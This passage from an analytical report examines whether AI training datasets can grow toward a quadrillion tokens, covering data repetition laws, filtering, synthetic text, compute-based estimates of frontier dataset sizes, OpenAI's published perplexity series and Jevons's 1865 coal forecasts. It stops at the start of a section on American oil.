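Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, built this effect into a scaling law. They kept the effective-token formula but let R* vary with model size and the number of distinct tokens per parameter. They fitted it to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, using more than 250,000 hours of H100 time, and found that R* fell as either rose. At 20 tokens per parameter, R* was about 4 for a 600-million-parameter model and 2 for a 3-billion-parameter model. They concluded that four epochs is good advice only for models of around 3 billion parameters, and that larger models should use fewer.

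Sparse models were the strongest reason to want a quadrillion tokens, but *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that sparse mixture-of-experts models overfit faster than dense ones when they train on repeated text, and lose their advantage as repetition increases. The pattern was nearly the same for web pages, academic papers, code and encyclopedia articles. A developer who chose a very sparse model to make the best use of compute would therefore need more text and get less out of repeating it.

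The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) held the share of specialized text in a training mix constant and replaced some of the new text with repeats. Using Wikipedia articles twice raised the loss only modestly, but heavier repetition raised it much more. Repeating code and medical text also raised the loss, by different amounts.

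The differences between the fitted laws become enormous at the scale of the whole web. The table shows the most that repetition could ever get out of 100 trillion distinct tokens under each of them:

| Fitted law | Ceiling (trillion effective tokens) |
|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,640 |
| Same formula refitted by Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 1,500 |
| Same formula refitted by Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 880 |
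| Qin and colleagues, for a model with 5 trillion parameters | 110 |

The last figure would mean that repetition is almost useless to a frontier developer, but it is weak evidence because it comes from extending a curve to a model more than 8,000 times as large as any in the fit. The first figure is similarly weak because it assumes that R* stays at 15.4 for models and datasets of every size. Qin and colleagues found that this assumption fits even small models poorly.

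The overfitting penalty shows the same problem within a single study. Lovelace and colleagues fitted two versions of their law, one with a single term and one with four constants. Both fit the small runs well, accounting for 98.5 and 99.7 percent of the variation in loss. For a model with 20 trillion parameters and four passes over 100 trillion tokens, the one-term version gives a penalty of 0.014 and the four-constant version gives 1.7, which would nearly double the loss. The larger figure is hard to believe, but the small runs don't rule it out. The researchers say they can't confirm that their exponents hold at frontier scale.

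Small experiments can show that a few extra passes over the data do little harm when text is plentiful relative to the model's size, and that strong weight decay reduces that harm. But they cannot determine how much a fourth or tenth pass would help on a dataset a thousand times larger, because a slight error in a fitted exponent grows when extrapolated that far. They also reveal little about difficult skills. Models of that size almost never solve math and programming problems, so Qin and colleagues had to score theirs on how well they predicted the correct answers.

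The estimate of 300 trillion effective tokens on the indexed web assumes a 3- to 5-fold gain from repeating data. That assumption is reasonable under most of these laws, but under the most pessimistic one the estimate would be closer to the number of distinct tokens, 60 to 100 trillion.

### Larger models on the same text

A developer with a fixed dataset and growing compute can also put the extra compute into a larger model. The standard scaling law gives a limit on how much this could help:

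loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters (N), and the third is the loss added by having too few tokens (D). Muennighoff and colleagues used a value of 0.353 for both exponents. With equal exponents, these two terms are the same size when compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens. An infinitely large model trained on the same data would remove only the second term, which would halve the reducible part of the loss.

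With unlimited text, a developer would need 51 times as much compute for the same reduction, because the reducible loss falls with the 0.176th power of compute (half of 0.353) and 2^(1/0.176) is about 51. This factor is the same for any dataset size but varies with the fitted exponents. It is about 150 with the values from Lovelace and colleagues and about 230 with those from Qin and colleagues. Making the model larger can therefore substitute for a roughly 100-fold increase in compute, but only as its size approaches infinity.

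For 300 trillion tokens, the best model under the 2023 constants has about 15 trillion parameters and takes 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP to train. Going beyond that size gives diminishing returns:

| Model size and compute, relative to the best balance | Equivalent compute with unlimited text |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 times |
| 100 times | 18 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times |
| Infinite | 51 times |

Even the tenfold step would take 2.8 × 10^29 FLOP, more than the 2 × 10^29 that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. A developer with 2 × 10^29 FLOP and only 300 trillion tokens could train a model about seven times larger than the best size for that much text. By the same arithmetic, it would perform as well as a model trained with 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP and unlimited text, so the text shortage would waste less than a third of the compute. On these assumptions, developers could keep improving their models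 until 2030 without collecting a quadrillion tokens.

The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It treats 300 trillion effective tokens as all new, when most would be repeats, and repetition hurts larger models more. It also assumes that extra parameters keep their full value, whereas they lose value under the law that Muennighoff and colleagues published, which limits the gain to less than fivefold. Lovelace and colleagues found that this limit almost disappeared once they corrected the constants, but under Bryant and Liu's law, making a model too large would eventually do harm.

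### Filtering or repeating

Filters improve the average quality of the text but leave less of it, so a developer who filters strictly has to repeat the remaining text more often. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. They trained models on random samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples, which kept between 2.1 and 50 percent of the text.

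On a sample of 670 million tokens, small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions. Deliberately adding junk did surprisingly little harm. After enough passes over the data, a 330-million-parameter model even improved when the researchers added other web pages with their words in random order. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can keep good and bad text apart, and can still learn from a shuffled page that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together.

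The comparison puts the strictest filter at a disadvantage because it keeps only 2.1 percent of the 670 million tokens. That leaves 14 million, about the length of a hundred books, and any large model would overfit to so little text. For larger samples, the researchers used a milder filter that keeps 13 percent. Against this filter, a model with 1 billion parameters did better on unfiltered text than on filtered text after about one pass over 670 million unfiltered tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion.

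Mohri and colleagues extended this pattern to a 240-trillion-token collection of Common Crawl pages and estimated that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at around 10^30 FLOP. That is five times what Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. Filtering should therefore remain worthwhile for the rest of the decade, although developers may loosen their filters as compute grows. Mohri and colleagues also note that a random sample of the web contains fewer duplicates than the whole, which complicates extrapolation from small samples.

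Other experiments suggest that moderate filtering works better than strict filtering. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, training once on unfiltered text worked better than repeating strictly filtered text, but a moderate filter with some repetition was probably better than either. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compares the top 1 percent of text by quality with the next 9 percent. The top 1 percent was better early in training, but by 30 billion tokens it had been repeated many times and gave a higher loss, 2.80 compared with 2.33 for the next 9 percent.

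Strict filtering can still give better results when the model is small and the data is repeated only a few times. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes German models with 350 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, a model trained on 3.2 passes through quality-filtered text answered 14.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 9.1 percent for one trained on a single pass through a random selection. This is consistent with Mohri and colleagues' finding that filters help small models most.

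### Better data and better models

Gains from filtering are part of a wider improvement in training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much of the progress between 2019 and 2025 came from better data and how much from better model designs and training methods. For each year, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public dataset. They trained models with different combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

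At 10^19 FLOP, the largest budget tested, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 44.

At the classic ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. The smallest of the public datasets, the web pages used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, has around 9 billion tokens. A model trained at that ratio would not have used up even this dataset, so the factor of 12 reflects better text rather than more text. This supports the view that developers can get further with a limited stock of text by choosing it well, at least at this scale.

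Patel and Han give reasons why the result may not carry over to frontier models, whose training runs use about a hundred million times as much compute. A small model has little capacity, so its developer must be selective about its training data. A large model may benefit from almost any data, and strict selection would mean training it on the same data dozens of times. The experiment also understates the value of better recipes. Much research on model design made large-scale training possible by preventing failures that don't occur in small runs, so it doesn't improve the score of a model with a few hundred million parameters.

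They also leave open whether developers can keep improving data. They attribute past progress to people collecting more of the web and selecting from it better, but there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed stock. They did not test synthetic data, but they expect improvement in data to stall if synthetic data does little to expand the stock.

### Text written by models

A developer could reach a quadrillion distinct tokens by generating most of them, but it is less clear whether a model would learn much from them.

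The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse, the degradation that happens when each new model trains on text written by the one before. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, credit a 2023 paper by Shumailov and colleagues with introducing the term. Suppose a fact appears on one page in a million and a model writes a million pages. Even if the model reproduces the fact at that rate, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the new pages contains it. The next model then cannot learn it. Over several generations, rare facts and unusual styles disappear, and the text becomes more uniform. Seddik and colleagues proved in a simplified statistical model that collapse is unavoidable when training uses only synthetic text.

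Developers can avoid training that way by keeping the human-written text they already have. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares the two approaches by training sequences of language models. The models deteriorated when synthetic text replaced the original data, but adding each generation's text to the original data prevented this across a range of model sizes and designs. The web is closer to the second case, since AI-written pages are accumulating beside older ones.

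*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that even without collapse, the final model can be worse than one trained only on real data if synthetic text keeps accumulating. Seddik and colleagues estimated the maximum share of synthetic text that a mixture can safely contain. In a quadrillion-token dataset with 100 trillion tokens of human-written text, 90 percent would be synthetic.

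Synthetic text can also help. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write new text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a fresh model of the same size on both. The new model was clearly better than the one that wrote the text. The synthetic text added no new information about the world, so the gain must have come from learning more from the original text. Like repetition, synthetic text can help a developer get closer to the limit of a dataset, but that limit still depends on the original text.

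Rephrasing works on a similar principle. A model rewrites existing web pages in other forms, such as questions and answers, so that another model trains on the same content in different words. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maini and colleagues in which rephrased text made training about three times faster, and a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues in which a mixture with about 30 percent rephrased text made it 5 to 10 times faster. These figures measure how quickly a model reaches a given quality, not how much better it could eventually become, which is what matters to a developer who has run out of text.

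Qin and colleagues tested that more directly by comparing rephrasing with plain repetition. They generated up to 16 versions of each document. At 20 tokens per parameter, rephrasing was better for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, and repetition was better above 190 million. Their fitted law implies that rephrasing stops helping at around 7 billion parameters or when text is plentiful. But the model that did the rephrasing had only 1.7 billion parameters. A stronger model might add explanations or connections that the original lacked, but they didn't test this.

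Machine-made data is more promising for tasks with checkable answers. A program can run a piece of code to test whether it works, or compare a solution to a math problem with the known result, and the developer keeps only the successes. The checks add information the model didn't have about which of its attempts were right, so the selected text can be better than the model's average output. No comparable test exists for a history essay or a description of a town, and a model used to grade its own essays may accept its own mistakes. Checkable tasks can supply much useful training material in mathematics and programming, but they don't replace the variety of human writing.

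Generating text also takes compute. If the model generating the text is the same size as the one being trained, generation adds a third to the compute used for training. If the developer keeps only one token in three after checking, generation takes as much compute as training. A smaller generating model would need less. One with a trillion active parameters could produce a quadrillion tokens with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, about twice the compute reported for training GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI speculated in 2024 that synthetic data could substantially increase the data supply, but it did not include any in its estimate for 2030.

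## What developers have used up to 2026

A dataset that held 10 trillion tokens in spring 2024 and grew 2.4 times a year would hold about 100 trillion by December 2026. At 3.7 times a year, the highest published rate, it would hold about 320 trillion. Datasets listed up to August 2025 provide a fair test of both growth rates. For the largest training runs since then, the test depends heavily on outside estimates based on computing power, because developers such as OpenAI do not publish dataset sizes for their leading models.

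### Dataset sizes on record

The table compares the dataset sizes of eight models from Epoch AI's data with the value of each trend line in the month the model was released. The lines start at 10 trillion tokens in April 2024. All sizes are in trillions of tokens.

| Model | Released | Dataset | Line at 2.4 times | Line at 3.7 times | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 | 10 | 10 | Above both |
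| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 16 | 13 | 14 | Above both |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 18 | 15 | 18 | Above the first, on the second |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 | 18 | 25 | Below both |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 | 23 | 36 | Between them |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 | 25 | 39 | Between them |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 16 | 30 | 51 | Below both |
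| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23 | 31 | 55 | Below both |

The slower line matched the growth in dataset size well in its first year. The largest dataset in the table grew from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion, a factor of 2.4 in just over twelve months. Llama 3 was initially above the line only because Villalobos and colleagues chose a round 10 trillion as the starting point. A line starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion would have reached 37 trillion when Alibaba released Qwen3.

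DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 are weaker evidence against the trend than their positions below the line suggest. The line starts from the largest datasets of 2024, so it projects the largest dataset at each date, and most models should be below it. These three models do show that a developer could release a major model without keeping up with the trend. Moonshot's dataset for Kimi K2 was no larger than the one Meta had used for Llama 3.1 a year earlier.

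Typical datasets also grew at about the expected rate. The median dataset size in Epoch AI's table grew by a factor of 2.6, from 7.6 trillion tokens for 2024 models to 19.5 trillion for the 14 models listed for 2025.

Some of that growth came from developers catching up with one another. Alibaba increased its dataset twelvefold, from 3 trillion tokens in February 2024 to 36 trillion in April 2025. Meta had earlier gone from 2 trillion for Llama 2 to 15 trillion for Llama 3 in nine months, and then only doubled its dataset over the following year. A company that starts behind can grow quickly by collecting text that others already have, but once it catches up with the leaders it has to find text that nobody has used.

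Epoch AI lists 30 trillion training tokens for all three Llama 4 models, but its compute figures imply different amounts for the two smaller ones, Scout and Maverick. Both use 17 billion parameters per token. At six operations per parameter per token, Scout's 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to 40 trillion tokens and Maverick's 2.2 × 10^24 to only 22 trillion. Those amounts would put Scout above both lines and Maverick below both. Meta may well have used the same collection each time, with more than one pass through it for Scout and less than one for Maverick.

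Epoch AI's table ends in August 2025, when the slower trend line was at 31 trillion tokens. By December 2026, a dataset would have to be almost three times the size of Qwen3's to be on that line, and nine times the size of Qwen3's to be on the faster one.

### The entry for gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 150 trillion tokens, is the outlier in Epoch AI's table. It is far above both trend lines, the slower of which does not reach that level until spring 2027. If the figure were a disclosed dataset size, it would be the best single piece of evidence for fast growth.

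The table's token count for gpt-oss-120b is probably an estimate. The table doesn't show how it was derived, but dividing the model's listed compute of 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP by six times its 5.1 billion active parameters gives 160 trillion tokens, close to the entry. The same calculation for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with 3.6 billion active parameters, gives 25 trillion, compared with 23 trillion in the table.

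This agreement does not show which number came first, since Epoch AI often calculates compute from a dataset size that a developer has announced. The gap between OpenAI's two models is more informative. Developers tend to train models of one family on the same data, and the table lists 18 trillion tokens for both sizes of Qwen2.5 and 30 trillion for every Llama 4. OpenAI released its two models on the same day, yet their entries differ by a factor of 6.5. That difference would be strange for two datasets from one company, but would be expected if someone had estimated the compute first and calculated the token counts from it.

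The entry is weak evidence about the size of any developer's dataset, because a figure obtained this way counts every token seen, including repeats. The figure is also too high if the compute estimate covers reinforcement learning, the method used to train reasoning. A total of 150 trillion tokens is more than the 60 to 100 trillion that developers could usefully take from the indexed web, so OpenAI would have needed a great deal of repetition, synthetic text or private data to reach it.

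### Working back from computing power

For most leading models, outsiders have only estimates of compute, and often not even those. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven with the highest estimates come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic's absence from that group does not show that its training runs are smaller, because models without estimates cannot be ranked.

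Estimates of training compute usually start with the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical case with 3.7 million GPUs, the processors used for AI training. Together they could perform 2 × 10^22 operations a second. At 30 percent of that speed, they would complete a run of about 5 × 10^28 operations (FLOP) in 100 days.

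OpenAI has released enough information for a similar calculation for GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, as in Epoch AI's example. Under that example's assumptions for each chip's peak speed and the share of it achieved (30 percent), 100,000 chips would take 67 days to perform 9.4 × 10^26 operations.

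Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is the highest on record, at about 940 septillion calculations according to Our World in Data. It fits reports that frontier runs last around two months. Parekh notes that Epoch AI's estimates underpin the New York Times's numbers, so the newspaper's figure of nearly an octillion is not a separate estimate.

Converting operations to tokens also requires the number of active parameters. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)*, a forum post, points out that the total number of parameters hardly affects the cost of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, as its name indicates, has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. Dividing its compute of 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP by six times the active count gives 36 trillion tokens, which is the listed dataset size. Using the total count instead would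 give 3.4 trillion, less than a tenth of the listed size.

For closed models, outsiders usually know neither number, so they have to assume a ratio of tokens to active parameters. Other developers' ratios, calculated from Epoch AI's table, give a range of precedents for GPT-6 Astra:

| Precedent for the ratio | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens seen (trillion) | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
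| Classic compute-optimal ratio | 20 | 56 | 2.8 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 40 | 79 | 2.0 trillion |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 100 | 125 | 1.3 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 250 | 630 billion |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,600 | 500 | 310 billion |

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the slower trend line was at about 82 trillion tokens and the faster one at about 230 trillion. The model would have matched the slower line if trained on 43 tokens per active parameter, and the faster line if trained on 340. Both ratios are within the range that developers have used.

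Some of these models are better precedents for GPT-6 Astra than others. Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Behemoth, which have the lowest ratios, took by far the most compute, and a developer would be expected to overtrain its largest models least because of the cost. Those two ratios imply roughly 80 to 125 trillion tokens for GPT-6 Astra, which is on the slower line or somewhat above it. But both models are from Meta, and even Behemoth used less than a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's compute. The ratios for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 may be closer to what a company with over a billion weekly users would choose, since every active parameter adds to the cost of each reply.

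If half the compute went to reinforcement learning, every token count in the table would fall by 29 percent. If OpenAI also repeated its data for four epochs, the number of distinct tokens would be a quarter of that. Applying both adjustments to the classic ratio gives a dataset of about 10 trillion tokens, less than a third of what Alibaba listed for Qwen3 a year and a half earlier. The same compute estimate is therefore compatible with datasets from 10 trillion to 500 trillion tokens, although the low end is hard to believe.

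GPT-6 Astra was very probably not trained on a quadrillion tokens, even counting repeated tokens. With 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI could have processed that many only if the model had about 157 billion active parameters. That would be 6,400 tokens per active parameter, four times Qwen3's ratio.

xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is a useful second case. Epoch AI describes its hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP as 100 times larger than Grok 4, which implies 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 itself. A comment in the forum discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the scale of its reinforcement learning almost level with its pretraining. With half the compute left for pretraining, the classic ratio gives 29 trillion tokens, and the slower line was then at 30 trillion. Any overtraining would put Grok 4 above the line in tokens seen. The number of distinct tokens could still be lower.

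These estimates have not narrowed much over time. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Epoch AI's table lists 4.9 trillion data points, while Villalobos and colleagues estimated 13 trillion tokens. Part of the gap arises because the table's compute estimate is less than half of theirs.

### Claims of heavy overtraining

Patel and Han give much higher numbers in passing. While discussing their small-scale experiments on data quality, they write that frontier models are "up to 100x overtrained", which saves compute when the models generate text for reinforcement learning and for customers. They also compare a large model to a container ship that can carry "hundreds of trillions of tokens" of pretraining data.

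Neither remark is a measurement, and Patel and Han don't tie the numbers to a particular model. The two remarks are consistent with each other, since overtraining by 100 times means 2,000 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio a run with GPT-6 Astra's compute would process 560 trillion tokens. Qwen3, a large model, came close to that ratio with 1,600 tokens per parameter, though it used a two-hundredth of the compute.

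If Patel and Han are right, the leading companies have already passed the slower trend line in tokens seen and may have passed the faster one. It would still be unclear whether they did so with new text or with repetition and synthetic data. Patel and Han say synthetic data is "obviously being widely used at the labs", and hundreds of trillions of tokens would be hard to reach without it.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

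On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a rare direct look at its pretraining. In it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text, and he released the company's internal measurements as a first step (Pachocki, 2026). In his view, much of modern AI uses the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, so progress in prediction is central to progress in AI.

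The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss used in the training experiments. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token in the test text, so a lower value means better predictions.

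OpenAI measured 13 of its base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. All were tested on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and more recent models score below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. A score of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely next tokens, and a score of 0.76 is equivalent to choosing among 2.1.

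Most of the recent improvement came suddenly. Cotra and colleagues, writing for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the series and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a large improvement starting with GPT-5.3.

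This is good evidence against a lasting plateau in pretraining. If pretraining had already run out of gains for lack of text, the newest base models should have been only slightly better than earlier ones. Reinforcement learning cannot explain the fall, because the measurements were taken before that stage. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) followed on December 4 with a pretraining loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time.

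There are some doubts about the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small, and he reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict, so a real improvement could look like no change. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape might be an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

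None of this shows how many tokens developers used. Loss falls when a developer uses more data, but also when it trains a larger model, chooses better text or finds a more efficient training method. A plot against the date cannot separate these causes. Raschka wrote that he would still love to see the same results plotted against training compute, but even that plot would not show how developers divided the compute between model size and data.

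The test text is also a problem because it consists of code. OpenAI could have improved its scores by raising the share of code in its training mix, without using more tokens in total. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains.

Around March 2026, Brockman described a new OpenAI model as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, explains this by saying that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problems, it could apply all the accumulated research at once and use computing power that had been growing in the meantime. The commenter treats this as the default explanation, not an established fact. Larger datasets may have contributed to the change, but the explanation doesn't require them.

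OpenAI's loss is an unreliable measure of how much training data it used. In the years when the loss barely moved, other developers' disclosed datasets grew from a few trillion tokens to tens of trillions. Someone estimating the size of OpenAI's datasets from its loss would have concluded in late 2025 that they had stopped growing, and a year later that they were growing faster than ever, but either conclusion could have been wrong.

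### Quadrillions of other tokens

Several published token counts already exceed a quadrillion, but none is for a language model's training dataset. The best known is Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, which includes both the text its models process and the text they generate for users. Parekh gives the daily total as about 100 trillion tokens, up from about 0.3 trillion two years earlier. That is growth of roughly 18 times a year, compared with 2.4 times for the training trend line. If a tenth of the monthly total were newly generated text, Google's models would produce a quadrillion tokens in about three months. Almost all of that text would be answers to particular requests, and much of it would be private or repetitive, so Google would have to filter it before using any for training.

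Nvidia has a stronger claim because its figure does describe training data. Parekh cites the company's statement in January 2025 that it had trained its Cosmos models, which simulate physical scenes for robots and vehicles, on 20 million hours of video, or about 9 quadrillion tokens. At face value, this makes the first quadrillion-token training dataset almost two years old. However, Nvidia's total equals 125,000 tokens per second of video. At the 22 tokens per second that Epoch AI considers equivalent in information to text, the same footage would come to about 1.6 trillion tokens, a tenth of Llama 3's dataset.

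Reinforcement learning tokens are the hardest to separate from pretraining tokens, because the model learns from both. Developers seldom say how many they use, but the number can be estimated roughly from compute. Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, so a developer that spent equal compute on both stages, and trained on every token it generated, would generate three tokens for every four in pretraining. If it trained on only one attempt in three, it would generate six for every four, because discarded attempts take less compute than the ones the model learns from.

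For Grok 4, this comes to 22 to 43 trillion generated tokens, assuming the classic ratio and an equal split of compute between the two stages. The true number could be much lower if the stages were equal in chip time instead of operations. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* explains that when a model generates text, the chips spend much of their time moving all its parameters through memory, including the inactive ones, so they complete fewer operations per hour than in pretraining.

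Tokens produced this way do not belong on the trend line, because a model generates them from a much smaller set of human-made problems and they use almost none of the stock of human text. A company could add them to its pretraining total and announce a larger training run. With the compute expected by 2030, that total might pass a quadrillion tokens well before the dataset did.

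## Earlier forecasts of running out: coal, oil and web text

Since at least 1865, people have predicted that an industry would outgrow its raw material, and some of those predictions can now be checked. They tend to go wrong either by projecting growth past a limit that will stop it or by treating a limit as fixed when new methods are about to move it. The histories of British coal, American oil and web text include both errors.

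### Coal in Britain

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons asked in *The Coal Question* how long British industry could keep growing on British coal. Official figures for coal output went back only to 1854, and several estimates from just before then were little more than half the true amount. Between 1854 and 1863, output grew from 64.7 million to 86.3 million tons, or 3.26 percent a year. Comparing two boom years, 1854 and 1861, gave a rate of 3.7 percent, and Jevons settled on 3.5 percent.

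The choice makes a large difference over a century. Starting from 83.6 million tons in 1861, the lower rate gives about 2,070 million tons in 1961 and the higher one about 3,160 million. Jevons's own rate gave 2,607.5 million.

At that rate Britain would use about 100 billion tons in the 110 years to 1970. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that the country had 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface, and the deepest mine at the time reached only 2,500 feet. Jevons concluded that "we can never advance to the higher amounts of consumption supposed". He expected the higher cost of deeper coal, not the exhaustion of the coal, to slow growth noticeably in less than a hundred years.

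The table compares his line with actual output in millions of tons. The output figures up to 1911 come from *Coal Production for United Kingdom* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The 1961 figure comes from *Coal Production* in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament.

| Year | Jevons's line | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 117.9 | 117.4 |
| 1881 | 166.3 | 154.2 |
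| 1891 | 234.7 | 185.5 |
| 1901 | 331.0 | 219.0 |
| 1911 | 466.9 | 271.9 |
| 1961 | 2,607.5 | 181.9 |

The 1961 figure leaves out coal from surface mines, but including it would change little. In July of that year the Minister of Power expected the industry to produce "not far short of 190 million tons" (Hansard, 1961). The line was therefore too high by a factor of about 14. It had been almost exactly right after ten years and only 8 percent too high after twenty, so a decade of close agreement was little guide to the rest of the century.

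Jevons also guessed, more cautiously, that if something checked growth within fifty years, annual consumption would by then probably be four times its level when he wrote. Output peaked in 1913 at 287.4 million tons, 3.4 times his figure for 1861.

Many readers nevertheless took the line as a prediction. A. W. Flux, who edited the 1906 edition of *The Coal Question*, complained that two Royal Commissions had read it this way and dismissed Jevons's argument because output was below the line. But Jevons had said that growth must slow. Some critics made their own tables, in which the growth rate kept falling as it had in recent years. Flux objected that they were repeating the mistake they accused Jevons of making, by assuming that recent rates of change would continue far into the future.

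Villalobos and colleagues also published the quadrillion-token line with a warning that such growth could not continue. But they gave it half the weight in their forecast of demand, so they did expect datasets to stay near it for several years.

### What stopped the growth of coal

Jevons was right that growth would slow, but coal did not run out. By the end of 1913, British mines had produced about 9 billion tons since 1861, a ninth of Hull's estimate. Even if they had continued at the peak rate every year since, the total would be less than half his estimate. In 2025 they produced 120,000 tonnes, according to the UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026), which attributes the fall in supply since 2000 to lower demand.

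Comparing growth with the stock gives the latest possible date for the growth to end, but it can end much earlier for other reasons. Flux calculated that even 2 percent annual growth would bring yearly output to about 1,500 million tons by the end of the twentieth century. He, too, was arguing that the growth could not last. Output in 2000 was about 30 million tonnes.

Jevons made the opposite error about imports. He called a future in which Britain bought its coal from abroad "a commercial impossibility and absurdity". He argued that Britain could import cotton or timber because cheap coal powered the factories that paid for them, but that it could not import coal in the same way. If the coal were abroad, industry would move there to save on freight. Yet Our World in Data reports that British coal imports have exceeded domestic production since 2001. Jevons had assumed that only domestic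 coal could support a rich industrial economy.

### How long a stock lasts when its use keeps growing

The physicist Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, gave the general formula for a calculation like Jevons's. Suppose a country has a stock R, uses an amount r each year at present, and increases its use at a steady rate k. After t years its annual use is r × e^(kt). Adding up all use from now until year T gives:

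total use = (r/k) × (e^(kT) − 1)

The stock runs out when this total equals R. Solving for T gives the depletion formula:

T = (1/k) × ln(kR/r + 1)

In 1861, Britain had 83,000 million tons of coal (R), used 83.6 million tons a year (r) and was increasing its use by about 3.5% a year (k = 0.035). This makes kR/r 34.7. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 3.58, and dividing by 0.035 gives 102 years, or exhaustion in 1963. At the 1861 rate of use, the coal would have lasted 993 years.

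The formula also shows why the size of the stock matters less than people expect:

| Stock of coal | Years until exhaustion at 3.5 percent growth |
|---|---|
| Hull's estimate | 102 |
| Half as much again | 114 |
| Ten times as much | 167 |

Jevons had already written that the exact stock of coal was "not the matter of chief moment". He thought 50% more coal would postpone the end of growth by perhaps a generation, but by the formula it would add only 11 years.

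The model's main assumption, which Bartlett stated explicitly, is that use grows steadily until the resource is gone and then immediately drops to zero. No mine or oil field works that way, so T is best read as the longest that growth at rate k could last, provided that R is correct. Jevons had put the same integral in a footnote 113 years before Bartlett.

### Oil in the United States

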